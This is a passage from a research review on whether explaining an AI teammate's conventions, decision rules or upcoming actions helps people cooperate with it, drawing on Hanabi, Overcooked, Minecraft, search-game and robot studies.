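As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication. Fukushima and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people played Hanabi with an AI, but they don't mention any in which players were told the AI's convention. Researchers have run larger studies since 2023, but on other questions. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play with AI agents to find out which measurable properties of an agent are associated with people's preferences. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) includes an experiment in which 94 people each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a trained one. The researchers didn't tell players which type of partner they had until both games with it were over.

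Many people do share written conventions, however, such as the H-group conventions used on the platform hanab.live. Dizdarević and colleagues describe these as a collection of techniques that players combine according to their strength, rather than one fixed strategy.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of how much shared conventions help. The study paired 56 people of varying skill with human experts and with two AI agents trained on ordinary online games. The players couldn't chat and didn't know who their partners were.

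| Players' own description | With a human expert | With the two AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner (17 people) | 9.12 | 14.82 and 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23 people) | 14.57 | 19.48 and 18.52 |
| Expert (14 people) | 23.14 | 16.93 and 19.29 |

The other two people were new to the game. Experts did very well with each other without discussion, which the researchers attribute partly to a few well-known sets of conventions that experts recognise quickly. Skill must explain some of the difference between the rows, since experts also make fewer mistakes, but it doesn't easily explain why beginners scored lower with a human expert than with an AI. A more likely reason is that the experts gave and expected hints according to conventions the beginners had never learned. The groups are small, with standard errors above two points for the beginners, and nobody tested whether explaining the experts'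 conventions to the beginners would have helped.

A full set of human conventions also contains much more than Hu and Sadigh's one-line rule. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) found that about 4% of the cards people played on hanab.live came right after a hint that pointed to a different card. When that hint named a colour, the cards failed 61 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted, so players were getting information about cards the hints didn't point to. Not every such convention will fit into a short briefing. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI research, calls it impractical for people to memorise nuanced policies.

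Current AI systems can read much longer guides. When Chirra and colleagues tested such systems with the bot that follows the H-group conventions, the guide most helped those that scored lowest without it. Scores rose from 7.42 to 18.54 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.09 to 19.98 for its GPT-6 Astra, and from 12.38 to 18.21 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. This fits the idea that telling a partner the rule helps most when the partner would otherwise guess wrong. The guide made little difference when these systems played with bots trained on human games, as was also true of Claude Fable 5.1.

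The number of players may matter too. The conventions helped DeepSeek-R1 in two-player games, but Dizdarević and colleagues found almost no change in three-player games (14.38 without the conventions and 14.62 with them), though they ran only 100 games. Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which a person and a current model read the same page of conventions before their first game together.

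## Explaining how the AI decides, by manual, status line or decision tree

Hu and Sadigh could describe their Hanabi agents in one sentence because they had trained the agents to follow it. Most AI partners need a longer explanation. Suppose an AI fetches materials while a person builds a house. It chops wood when the shared chest runs low, unless the person is already chopping. A status line would show only the AI's current action, such as "Chopping birch wood". A manual would explain the rule in prose before the game. A decision tree would show the rule as a chart of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the chest low on wood?" and "Is the human chopping?", with an action at the end of each path.

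Players can read a status line at a glance, but it gives them little idea of what the AI will do when the situation changes. A decision tree covers every situation, but players have to find time to read it.

### Reading a manual or practising with the AI

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared reading about an AI with practising alongside it. Sixty people played a search game in which they flew one aircraft and a rule-based AI flew another. Each team had four minutes to identify the targets on a map as neutral or hostile, and to identify the hostile targets' weapons. An aircraft could identify a target from a safe distance, but identifying a weapon meant flying within its range and risking damage. The AI's aircraft was tougher, so it made sense to send the AI to identify the weapons. People could steer the AI directly, set its priorities or leave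 it on automatic.

One group of 20 read a six-page manual on how the AI planned its path and chose targets, its strengths and weaknesses, and some technical details. A second group flew a practice round with the AI, while the other two groups practised alone. The researchers told the third group only that the AI would help search and how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds.

| | Manual | Practice | Neither |
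|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score (standard deviation) | 1287 (140) | 1295 (253) | 1275 (236) |
| Correct answers about the AI, out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

The two informed groups divided the work better. They ordered the AI to identify weapons more often than the third group did (*p* = 0.021) and to identify targets less often (*p* = 0.0007). The difference was largest in the first two rounds, because the third group gradually discovered the same strategy by playing.

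It is less clear whether they understood the AI's decisions better. On a quiz about what the AI would do in three situations, the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.37). People could divide the work well without knowing how the AI made decisions. They mainly needed to know that its aircraft could survive more damage. The manual described both the AI's abilities and its decisions, so the experiment can't show how much the description of its decisions contributed.

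### Why a better strategy left the average score unchanged

The scoring rules explain much of this. A team earned 10 points for each target, 5 for each weapon and 70 for each health point it had left. It also earned 15 points for each second left on the clock, but only if it had identified everything. A cautious player who left all the weapons to the AI typically scored about 1300, with 600 for the targets and 700 for an undamaged aircraft. Such a player never earned the time bonus, because the AI couldn't identify every weapon alone in four minutes.

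The bonus could be large, and the fastest finish, 84 seconds early, earned 1260 points. But players had to risk their own aircraft to finish early, and many lost more points through damage than they gained from the bonus. The cautious strategy therefore prevented both the worst and the best scores, which left the average about the same.

Most of the cautious players had read the manual. This group also steered the AI directly more often and used automatic mode less. Its scores varied less, which fits the explanation, but the difference in spread was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.184). The study was too small to rule out a useful effect on the average score. If the standard deviations in the table describe differences between people, the 95% interval for the manual runs from about 110 points worse than no information to 140 points better.

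Four rounds may also have been too few, because a long manual may take several games to help. The manual group had the highest average in the last round, and eight of its 20 members said they had needed a round or two before they could use what they had read.

People who practised with the AI learned different things from those who read the manual. Eight people in the practice group found automatic mode effective, compared with two in the other groups. Six people who hadn't practised avoided this mode because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment when points were at stake. People who read the manual were more likely to explain the AI's behaviour by its internal rules. The practice group reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a manual with practice, but none of their groups had both.

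### What people understand from a status line or a tree

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested explanations that stay on the screen during play. In their version of the building game Minecraft, a person and an AI work together on a house of 89 pieces. The AI gathers materials and makes tools, and only the person can build.

The researchers wrote the AI's policy by hand as two small decision trees. The AI uses the first to guess what the human is doing and the second to choose its own next job based on that guess. Each tree has four possible outcomes, and the second tree changes as the house is built. Because the AI actually follows these trees, displaying them shows accurately how it decides.

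In the first experiment, 48 people watched three recordings of about ten minutes each. One had no explanation, one had a status line, and one showed the decision trees with the current path highlighted. Every two minutes the recording stopped and people answered questions about three levels of situation awareness.

| Level | Example of a question | Status line | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing what is happening | How much wood is in the chest? | No clear gain | No clear gain |
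| Understanding how the AI decides | Does the AI consider whether the human is crafting? | Better (*p* < 0.05) | Better (*p* < 0.001) |
| Predicting what comes next | What will the AI do after its current action? | No clear gain | Better (*p* < 0.05) |

The overall tests were significant for understanding (χ²(2) = 34.2, *p* < 0.001) and prediction (*F*(2, 94) = 4.01, *p* < 0.05). The tree also led to better understanding than the status line. Neither the tree nor the status line helped at the first level, probably because everyone could already see the game from both players' viewpoints.

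These results show that people can read a small tree and remember it for a few minutes, but not that they can use one while playing. The viewers had nothing else to do, and several questions were about conditions that appear in the tree itself, such as whether the AI checks the amount of wood in the chest.

### Novices and experts in Minecraft

The second experiment tested explanations during play. Thirty people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience first built the house alone. They then built it three times with an AI, once without an explanation, once with the status line and once with the tree, in random order. The researchers told them they would work with three different AIs, but all three ran the same program. The researchers measured performance by the time taken to finish the house.

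The researchers noticed two clusters in how fast people had built alone, and they called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. The explanations seemed to affect the two groups differently:

- **Novices** finished faster with the status line than with no explanation or with the tree (both *p* < 0.05). The tree gave them no benefit. The overall test for novices was *F*(2, 22) = 4.67, *p* < 0.05.
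- **Experts** took longer with an explanation than without one (*t*(33) = 2.09, *p* < 0.05). Those whose display left out the AI's guesses about the human finished sooner than those whose display included them (*F*(1, 15) = 5.27, *p* < 0.05).

This finding needs replication before anyone designs a system around it. The solo build came before the games with the AI, so the explanations can't have affected who counted as an expert. But the researchers decided to split the group only after seeing the data, and a different split could have given different results. The evidence within each group is also modest, with test statistics that correspond to *p*-values of about 0.02 for the novices and 0.04 for each of the two expert results. The paper reports no direct test of whether novices and experts responded differently, which is the question that matters most for design.

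Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts already knew fairly well what a helpful partner would do, so the effort of reading the display outweighed what they learned from it. Scores on the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, don't support this account because they did not differ significantly between the explanations. A questionnaire filled in after the game may miss the effort of many short glances, but the study didn't record where people looked.

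The tree didn't make either group faster, but people rated the AI with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the same AI without an explanation. Trust ratings were also higher with the tree, but only among people whose display left out the AI's guesses about them.

### Status messages from a trained AI

An accurate status line is easy to write for an AI that follows a hand-written tree. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tried to provide one for a trained AI in Overcooked. One part of their agent chooses among 12 small jobs, such as fetching an onion or serving a soup, and the other makes the movements. They turned the chosen job into a short message, for example that the agent was going to pick up a dish.

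The agent reconsiders its job at every time step, and in a pilot test its constant messages overwhelmed people. The final system therefore sent messages only at moments that mattered for coordination, such as when the human stood in the agent's way, and waited at least six seconds between them.

Thirty-eight people each played four 80-second games in the Counter Circuit kitchen. Fourteen received no messages, 14 saw them as text and 10 heard them. The average score was 125 without messages and 114 with them (*p* = 0.136). People with messages improved faster, by 9.3 points per game compared with 4.6 (*p* = 0.087). Neither difference was statistically significant.

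The people with messages may have improved faster because they were catching up after a slower start. If the reported scores are averages over the four games, straight lines with these slopes rise from about 100 to 128 points with messages and from about 118 to 132 without, so the people with messages would still have been slightly behind in the last game. Most participants were experienced gamers, so their lower average with messages fits the slowdown among Minecraft experts. But the study had too few people to detect anything except a large effect, and it didn't compare experienced gamers with beginners.

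Several players in the text group said they didn't notice the messages until the later games because they were watching the middle of the screen. Others noticed that the agent often announced one job and then did another. One of them stopped relying on the messages and watched the agent's movements instead.

The messages were accurate when the system sent them, but the agent had no plan to stick to, so its choice could change a moment later. People seem to hear "I'm going to get a dish" as a commitment, so an accurate report of the AI's current choice can still mislead them about its next action. Spoken messages also lowered people's sense of a bond with the agent, to 3.23 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.26 for text and 4.65 for no messages. Fernandes and Sardinha suspect that speech made it harder to ignore announcements that the agent didn't follow through on.

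### Reading and editing a tree between games

Players don't have to divide their attention if they can study the explanation between games. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Overcooked with 50 people in five groups of ten. Everyone played four games in each of two kitchens. In Forced Coordination, neither player can serve a soup alone. In Optional Collaboration, players can work alone, but soups with mixed ingredients earn more points and are easier to make together.

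| Group | AI partner | What happened between games |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Decision tree | The person changed the tree |
| Self-update | Decision tree | The AI retrained for five minutes and the person saw the resulting tree |
| View | Decision tree | The person saw the tree, which stayed the same |
| Hidden | Same tree as in View | The person saw nothing |
| Opaque | Neural network | The person saw nothing |

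Comparing the View and Hidden groups is the cleanest test of whether telling people the AI's strategy helps, because both groups played with the same AI and differed only in whether they saw its decision tree. Seeing the tree brought no clear benefit in either kitchen. Demands on people's attention during play can't explain this result, because they read the tree before the next game started.

The trees themselves are a better explanation. The researchers had trained large trees and then pruned the branches that the AI could never reach. This left two possible outcomes in Forced Coordination and three in Optional Collaboration, so people could probably learn much of the AI's behaviour by watching it. Each outcome was also a set of probabilities for different actions, so even someone who had memorised the tree couldn't be sure what the AI would do next. With ten people per group, the study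 was also too small to detect anything but a large benefit.

In Optional Collaboration, people who could edit the tree scored higher than those who could only look at it, and they improved significantly over the four games (*p* < 0.01). The self-update group also improved. In Forced Coordination, no group improved significantly. Someone who edits the tree is also telling the AI how to play, so the benefit of editing isn't evidence that reading the tree helps.

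The opaque network achieved the best results, beating all four tree groups in Forced Coordination and every group except Edit in Optional Collaboration. But it was already a stronger player. With their training partners, the networks averaged 403 points in the first kitchen and 295 in the second, while the trees averaged 315 and 171. Being readable didn't make up for the trees' weaker play, but we can't tell from this comparison whether people would do better with a readable partner or an opaque one of equal strength.

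That comparison has become easier to run, because policies that people can read can now also play well. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a decision tree for Overcooked and revised it after trial games. With unfamiliar AI partners, the tree outscored every earlier method in 8 of 10 combinations of kitchen and starting position. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, it averaged 118 and 116 points from the two positions, while the best trained network averaged 85 and 86. The study also tested different versions of the tree with people, but didn't compare showing the tree with hiding it.

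In the 2024 study, ratings mostly followed performance. In Optional Collaboration, people rated the editable tree and the opaque network about equally fluent as partners, and both as more fluent than the hidden tree. In Forced Coordination, ratings did not differ between any of the groups, even though the network scored higher. Being able to change a partner may make people more forgiving of it, but groups of ten are too small to tell.

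### How much detail players can use

More detail helps only if it changes what the player does. The status line in Minecraft may have worked for novices because they could act on it at once. If the AI is already fetching stone, the person can do something else. The decision tree adds what the AI would do under other conditions, which is useful mainly to someone planning several steps ahead. A novice still searching for the right block has little time for that, and an expert may already have guessed most of it.

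The interviews by Bowers and colleagues give the most direct evidence of what people use. Of the 60 participants, 23 valued knowing how the AI made decisions, especially how it planned its path and chose targets. Thirteen, nine of whom had read the manual, mentioned its strengths and weaknesses. Most people said the two formulas behind the AI's automatic mode were too complex to use during the game.

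Under one of those formulas, the AI concentrates on a quarter of the map if that quarter has at least seven more unknown targets than the next most crowded one. To apply this rule, a player would have to keep counting targets in all four quarters. "The AI heads for the most crowded area when it clearly stands out" is less exact, but a player could use it at a glance. Leaving out the threshold will sometimes make the description wrong, but the simpler version may still be better if people would ignore the exact one.

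The right amount of detail also depends on the reader's expertise, which can mean several things. The Minecraft experts were fast builders. In the 2024 Overcooked study, gaming experience made no significant difference, but people who were familiar with decision trees improved more in Optional Collaboration (*p* < 0.01). Ratings of the editing screen varied widely around an average of 58 out of 100. The tree format may therefore keep some people from benefiting, and the same information in plain sentences might suit them better.

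Knowing about AI doesn't guarantee a better understanding of the explanation either. In the two informed groups of the search game, people with machine-learning experience answered fewer quiz questions correctly than people without it (1.45 compared with 2.11). Bowers and colleagues think the experienced people may have relied on what they knew about other systems. The groups were small, so the evidence is tentative, but it suggests that a manual should include the ways the AI differs from what an expert would expect.

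Letting people ask questions is another way to fit the detail to the reader. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this in Minecraft. After a game, the player can replay it from both partners' viewpoints and ask GPT-4 why the AI acted as it did. The paper also introduces a test environment, but it leaves open how the tool affects the next game's score.

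### Summaries of a policy

A neural network may be too complex to show as a readable decision tree, but researchers can still summarise what it usually does, with a written description or a few well-chosen examples of the AI in action. They often test these policy summaries by asking people to predict what the AI will do. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) showed summaries to 147 people and asked them to predict the AI's actions in situations that the summary didn't include.

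The choice of examples affects how well people judge when to take over from an AI. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) used a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a motorway and badly in the leftmost one. The researchers trained a small model on different sets of five driving episodes and scored each set by how well the model then predicted the car's actions elsewhere. Next, 160 people watched either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set, then looked at pairs of new scenes and chose the one in which they would take over from the AI. People who had watched the high-scoring set made better choices (*p* = 0.02).

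In a pilot test, people found a summary of seven episodes too long. They also paid so much attention to collisions that they overlooked differences in speed and lane changes. If a summary includes one dramatic mistake, people may therefore learn little about the AI's ordinary behaviour, which is what a teammate usually needs to know.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) automated the task of putting an AI's policy into words. They trained a decision tree to imitate the AI, took the path that led to a particular action, and had a language model explain that path in plain English. People predicted the AI's next actions more accurately with these explanations and found them about as helpful as a human expert's.

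The method can misdescribe the AI because the tree may imitate it imperfectly or the language model may add something untrue. The same study found that people without technical training struggled to spot facts the language model had invented. The study used GPT-4 and other models of that period. Current models may invent less, but an experimenter would still need to check each statement against the AI's actual play.

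Other recent studies also test understanding. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), people compared written summaries with video summaries and tried to match each one to the right agent. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about summaries of several agents working together. None of these summary studies had people play a cooperative game with the AI they had learned about, so the summaries' effect on the joint score is unknown.

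In the study of several agents, the simpler summaries showed each agent's most likely sequence of tasks separately. This can misrepresent what the agents do together, which matters especially for teamwork. For example, an Overcooked AI might usually fetch onions but switch to dishes whenever its partner brings the onions. A person who has read that "the AI fetches onions" might go for a dish, unaware that the AI would adapt to either choice. They would know this if they had read that "the AI fetches whatever you aren't fetching".

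## Showing or announcing the AI's next moves during play

A summary read before a game has to cover how the AI reacts to whatever its partner does, while a display during play only has to show the AI's next few steps correctly. Two Overcooked studies tested such displays. In one, arrows showing the AI's next three actions raised the joint score in four of five kitchens. In the other, people who saw the AI's goals and movements trusted it more but scored no better.

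### Arrows for the next three actions

An AI trained by reinforcement learning usually picks one action at a time, so it has no plan to show. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) solved this in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* by training a second neural network to predict the AI's actions. The predictor needs only records of the AI's games, so the method should work with almost any AI partner.

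To collect those records, the researchers paired the AI with a copy of itself and with other trained agents. They used versions of these agents that earned about 35%, 70% and 100% of their best score, to include both weak and strong partners. The predictor used the ten most recent time steps to guess the AI's next three actions. Each action could be a move in one of four directions, an interaction with an object such as a pot, or a wait. The screen showed these guesses as arrows and icons on the squares where the AI was predicted to be.

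Eighty-seven people took part in three groups. One group saw no predictions, another saw the predictor's arrows, and the third saw random arrows without knowing they were random. Everyone played one 80-second game with each of two AI partners in each of five kitchens, for ten games in total. One partner had trained by self-play and was strong but inflexible. The other had trained by fictitious co-play, which means practising with a varied group of saved agents, and it adjusted better to people. The score included partial credit for soups unfinished at the end.

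| Kitchen | Actions predicted correctly, self-play partner | Actions predicted correctly, co-play partner | Effect of the predictor's arrows on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 82% | 87% | Higher |
| Double Rings | 62% | 78% | Higher |
| Double Counters | 66% | 77% | Higher |
| Matrix | 60% | 77% | Higher |
| Clear Division | 78% | 83% | No clear change |

In the first four kitchens, people scored significantly higher with the predictor's arrows than with no arrows, even after correction for multiple comparisons. Across all five kitchens, the three groups differed with both the self-play partner (*H*(2) = 10.83, *p* = 0.004) and the co-play partner (*H*(2) = 15.23, *p* < 0.001). These overall tests treat each person's five games as if five different people had played them, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The tests for single kitchens avoid this problem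 because they use one game per person with each partner.

The overall effect was modest. The test results imply that a person's group accounts for about 3% of the variation in how the games rank by score. Much of the rest must come from the kitchens, since some allow far more soups than others.

Recordings of the games suggest that the arrows helped people who saw them in time to step out of the AI's way. In one scene, the AI is carrying a soup to the serving counter and can go either way around an obstacle. The co-play partner takes the upper route, while the self-play partner takes the lower one even though the human is standing in it.

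### What the random arrows rule out

The random arrows were a placebo statement, meaning a message with the same form as the real one but no true information about the partner. Without them, we couldn't tell whether people did better because the real arrows were informative or because any arrows would have made them try harder or watch their partner more closely. People with random arrows did not score noticeably better than people with none, which counts against the second explanation.

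The random arrows were an imperfect placebo because people could partly tell that they were useless. People who saw them were less satisfied with the predictor than people who saw the real predictions (*p* = 0.021 with the self-play partner and *p* < 0.001 with the co-play partner). Anyone who noticed that the arrows were useless would stop expecting help from them, so this group doesn't fully test the effect of expecting help. Arrows taken from a recording of another game would look more like real play and be harder to dismiss.

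Random arrows can also distract or mislead people. Players rated their cooperation as more efficient with the real arrows than with the random ones, but not clearly more efficient than with none. Comparing only real and random arrows could therefore exaggerate the benefit of the real ones. Wang and colleagues avoided this by including a group without arrows.

People who saw the real arrows also rated their ability to predict the AI's intentions higher than both other groups did. This rating, from a single question after each game, was the study's measure of situation awareness. The researchers didn't ask about trust.

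### Why the arrows didn't help in Clear Division

Poor predictions can't explain the result in Clear Division, where the predictor got 78% and 83% of the actions right. In Matrix, people benefited even though the predictor got only 60% of the self-play partner's actions right.

The better explanation is that people didn't need the arrows, meaning that *p* was already high in the model of what a statement is worth. In Clear Division, one player can fill the pots at the top while the other serves the soup, and their paths hardly cross. In the recordings, most teams settled on this division by themselves. The co-play partner also had no clear advantage over the self-play partner there, which fits the idea that the kitchen requires little coordination.

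The effect of the kitchen is uncertain because everyone played Clear Division last, after eight games with the same two partners. By then, people may have learned the partners' habits or stopped looking at the arrows. Playing the kitchens in random order would have separated the kitchen's effect from that of practice.

The accuracy figures are for single actions, so they can overstate how often all three arrows are right. If 60% of the predicted actions are right, all three arrows are right at most 60% of the time, and possibly much less often. At 87%, all three are right between 60% and 87% of the time. People evidently don't need the whole path to be right. A correct first arrow may be enough to show which way the AI is going around a counter.

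The predictor was less accurate with people than with AI partners in seven of the ten combinations of kitchen and partner. The largest drop, from 76% to 60%, was with the self-play partner in the Matrix kitchen. Wang and colleagues suggest that people created situations missing from the training records. Testing a predictor only with AI partners can therefore overstate how accurate the predictions shown to people will be.

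### More trust for the same score

In *Trusting Artificial Agents*, Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023) used a simpler AI partner, a planning program adapted from the one Carroll and colleagues built for Overcooked. They drew on a theory that divides intentions into three levels. In Overcooked, these correspond roughly to the recipe the AI is making, its current task for that recipe, and its next movement.

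Sixty people each played 50 games of 50 seconds. Only half of them saw the AI's intentions on the screen. Players could choose among several recipes with onions and tomatoes. The games used ten kitchens, which the researchers rotated or flipped between blocks of ten games.

| Measure | People who saw the AI's intentions | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Joint score | No significant difference | *p* = 0.370 |
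| Trust in the AI | Higher | *p* = 0.028 |
| How much the AI seemed to contribute | Higher | *p* = 0.019 |
| Fluency | Possibly higher | *p* = 0.056 |
| Quality of the working relationship | No significant difference | Not significant |
| Number of key presses | Lower | *p* = 0.046 |

This experiment alone is not strong evidence that trust increased. The researchers tested four questionnaire scales, and neither the trust result nor the contribution result would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for four tests. But a later experiment with different people also found more trust, so the increase is probably real.

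Le Guillou and colleagues think informed players pressed fewer keys because they adapted to the AI's stated intentions and wasted fewer movements. They consider this more likely than players waiting for the AI to do the work. Informed players performed about as many useful actions as the others, such as picking up an ingredient or serving a soup, but should have performed fewer if they had been waiting for the AI. The number of useful actions correlated strongly with the score (*r* = 0.90).

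People who saw the AI's intentions gave it more credit for the team's work, but the difference in its measured share of the work was smaller. The division of work can also change without a visible change in the score. In the Overcooked study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), this happened when people played with an AI and took on more of the serving.

### When cooperating with the AI costs points

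A display that makes people cooperate more with the AI can lower the team's score if the AI plays poorly. *Communicating AI intentions to boost Human AI cooperation* (Berberian, Le Guillou and Pagliari, 2023) describes two further experiments with the same kind of display. In one, 68 people could also hand items to the AI. Those who saw its intentions spent a larger share of their actions passing it items (*p* = 0.003) and trusted it more (*p* = 0.047), but their teams scored significantly worse.

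The researchers blame the AI's poor play. An onion left to a slow or clumsy AI cook earns the team fewer points than one the human takes straight to the pot. Le Guillou and colleagues had already noticed that teams scored higher when the human did more, and lower when people thought the AI contributed more. These correlations don't prove that the AI held teams back, since skilled players both score more and leave less for their partner to do. The second experiment is better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to see the AI's intentions or not.

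In an Overcooked kitchen where one person can make a whole soup, working around a weak partner may lead to a higher score than working with it. A true statement that people understand and follow can then lower the score. The simple model of a statement's value leaves out this possibility because it assumes that matching the AI's convention always gives the highest score, as it does in Say-Select.

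*The Effect of Robot Skill Level and Communication in Rapid, Proximate Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lee, Paleja and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest test of whether the partner's skill matters. In the study, 42 people played table tennis alongside a robot arm. Either partner could return any ball within reach, and the team scored a point for each successful return. Of the 30 balls in a round, 14 landed where both could reach them, and people had about 0.6 seconds to decide whether to take one. In half the rounds, the robot called "Mine" or "Got it" whenever it was about to try for a ball.

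The researchers also varied the robot's skill by mistiming half of its strokes. The skilled version returned 65% of the balls in the shared area, while the unskilled version returned 30%. The calls lowered the team's score (*F*(1, 123) = 4.51, *p* = 0.037), mostly when the robot was unskilled (*p* = 0.047 for the difference). They didn't change trust (*p* = 0.497), but they made people feel less safe (*p* = 0.009).

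By calling "Mine", the robot truthfully announced that it would swing at the ball, but not whether it was likely to hit it well. People may have left more shared balls to the unskilled robot and lost most of them. The robot did attempt more shared balls when it called for them, though the increase was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues instead suggest that people couldn't process the call in 0.6 seconds while also judging the ball. Both explanations may be true, but overload alone doesn't easily explain why the calls did so little harm with the skilled robot.

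### Why the Overcooked results differ

The two Overcooked studies differ in so many ways that no single one can explain the results with certainty.

| | Wang and colleagues | Le Guillou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI partner | Two trained neural networks | Basic planning program |
| Display | Next three actions | Recipes and coming actions |
| Speed | 5 steps per second | 10 steps per second |
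| Games per person | 10 | 50 |
| Main score comparison | Separately for each kitchen | Averages over ten kitchens |
| Joint score | Higher in four of five kitchens | No significant difference |
| Trust | Not measured | Higher |

Partner skill is a likely cause, given the results with handed-over items and table tennis. Wang and colleagues' study is less helpful here because both of its AI partners were probably competent cooks. Its arrows raised the score with both, even though the self-play partner worked less well with people, which shows that a partner doesn't have to be especially cooperative for the display to help. No study seems to have compared play with and without the same display for both a strong and a weak partner in Overcooked.

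**The need to avoid collisions** has good support too. The arrows helped in kitchens where the players could block each other, but not in Clear Division, where the players rarely met. Le Guillou and colleagues suggest testing forced coordination in future work, which implies that their players could often manage alone. The group's third experiment came close to testing this. In half of the games, the 100 participants had access to ingredients that the AI couldn't reach, so they had to contribute. Seeing the AI's intentions made people feel more responsible for the result in those games, but Berberian and colleagues report no comparison of the scores.

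Game speed could also matter. At five steps per second, three predicted actions cover only 0.6 seconds. At ten steps per second, they would cover 0.3 seconds, barely enough for a person to see an arrow and press a key. Wang and colleagues slowed the game to give people more time to play. The spoken calls didn't help the table-tennis players, who also had 0.6 seconds. But a table-tennis player who decides late misses the ball, while an Overcooked player who reacts late usually loses only a step or two.

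Speed can't be the whole explanation. Even if the planning program's movements went by too fast to react to, its recipe stayed relevant for much longer, so people who saw its intentions had time to use that information.

Where the display appears probably matters more than what it shows. Le Guillou and colleagues displayed the AI's coming actions as well as its goals, so missing information about its actions can't explain why they found no gain. The text messages in Fernandes and Sardinha's study were easy to overlook, but arrows on the kitchen floor appear where the player is already looking, and they show the agent's route as well as its purpose.

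Le Guillou and colleagues averaged the scores over ten kitchens, which could have hidden a gain in two crowded kitchens. Playing fifty games also gave people much more time to learn the AI's habits by watching, which makes a display less valuable. But a hidden benefit is hard to reconcile with their graph of the scores, where the informed group seemed to do slightly worse.

The explanation that best fits the results is that a display raises the score when the players get in each other's way and the AI plays well enough to be worth accommodating. This explanation was formed after the results were known, and confirming it would require an experiment that varies both conditions. If it is right, displays should help more with today's stronger partners than with the planning program of 2023. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a newer agent achieved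 higher team scores with people than two comparison agents did, and the best programs written by language models in late 2026 coordinate well even with unfamiliar AI partners. But a stronger partner may also be easier to work with without a display, so adding one might help less.

### Asking the human to act

An AI can also ask its partner to do something instead of announcing its next move. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared requests with explanations. In an online task, 151 people watched videos of a robot and clicked buttons to help it carry a table out of a room. The pair could rotate the table so that the robot faced the door, which let its sensors detect the exit, or so that it faced the room. If they pushed in opposite directions, the table didn't move.

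The researchers made the worse direction look closer at the start so that many people would choose it. To decide whether to insist, speak or give in, the robot estimated how likely each person was to switch after a silent disagreement and how likely they were to obey a spoken command. It updated both estimates during the task. With a stubborn person, it eventually gave in, because carrying the table the worse way was still better than a standstill.

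| The robot's options | What it could say | People who switched to the better direction |
|---|---|---|
| Push or give in | Nothing | 60% |
| Push, give in or explain | "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| Push, give in or command | "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

Commands did significantly better than silence (*p* < 0.001) and explanations (*p* = 0.003). The difference between explanations and silence was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a follow-up with 52 more people, the robot dropped the words "I think", and 90% switched, which was not significantly more than the 79% in the original version.

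A command worked well in this task partly because it specified both partners' actions. The table can only turn clockwise if both push that way, so the command conveyed the robot's plan as well as its request. In Overcooked, by contrast, a human who hears "I'm going left" still has to work out what to do in response.

The result is weaker evidence about explanations in general, because "I think I know the best way" gives no plan or reason, and people couldn't check whether it was true. Several found it presumptuous, commenting, for example, "he thinks that he knows better than me". Nikolaidis and colleagues propose testing a more informative sentence, such as the robot telling people that it wouldn't be able to see the door.

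They also measured trust, by asking people how much they agreed that the robot was trustworthy. Ratings with commands were equivalent to those with the silent robot, to within half a point on a five-point scale. The researchers couldn't show the same for explanations and concluded that explanations failed to preserve trust. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because failing to prove two ratings equal doesn't prove that one is lower.

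The study measured only the share of people who switched, not a joint score. The values the researchers gave the robot for planning, 20 points for the better direction and 15 for the worse, suggest how much switching was worth. If everyone who didn't switch finished the worse way, the average would be 18 points with the silent robot and 20 with the commanding one, ignoring any time lost in disagreements. The share of people who obey can therefore rise much more than the score. The outcome also depends on the robot being right, because a command from a robot that had misjudged the room might have been just as persuasive.

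### Displays for working with real robots

Robot experiments often change the display and the robot's abilities together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a stated strategy. *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah, 2020) compared four ways for 12 experts to control a two-armed robot remotely. When the robot helped with planning, the work took about as long as under direct control, but several other measures improved, including collisions, repeated grasps and workload. The robot took over part of the work, so the study doesn't show what people gained from knowing its intentions.

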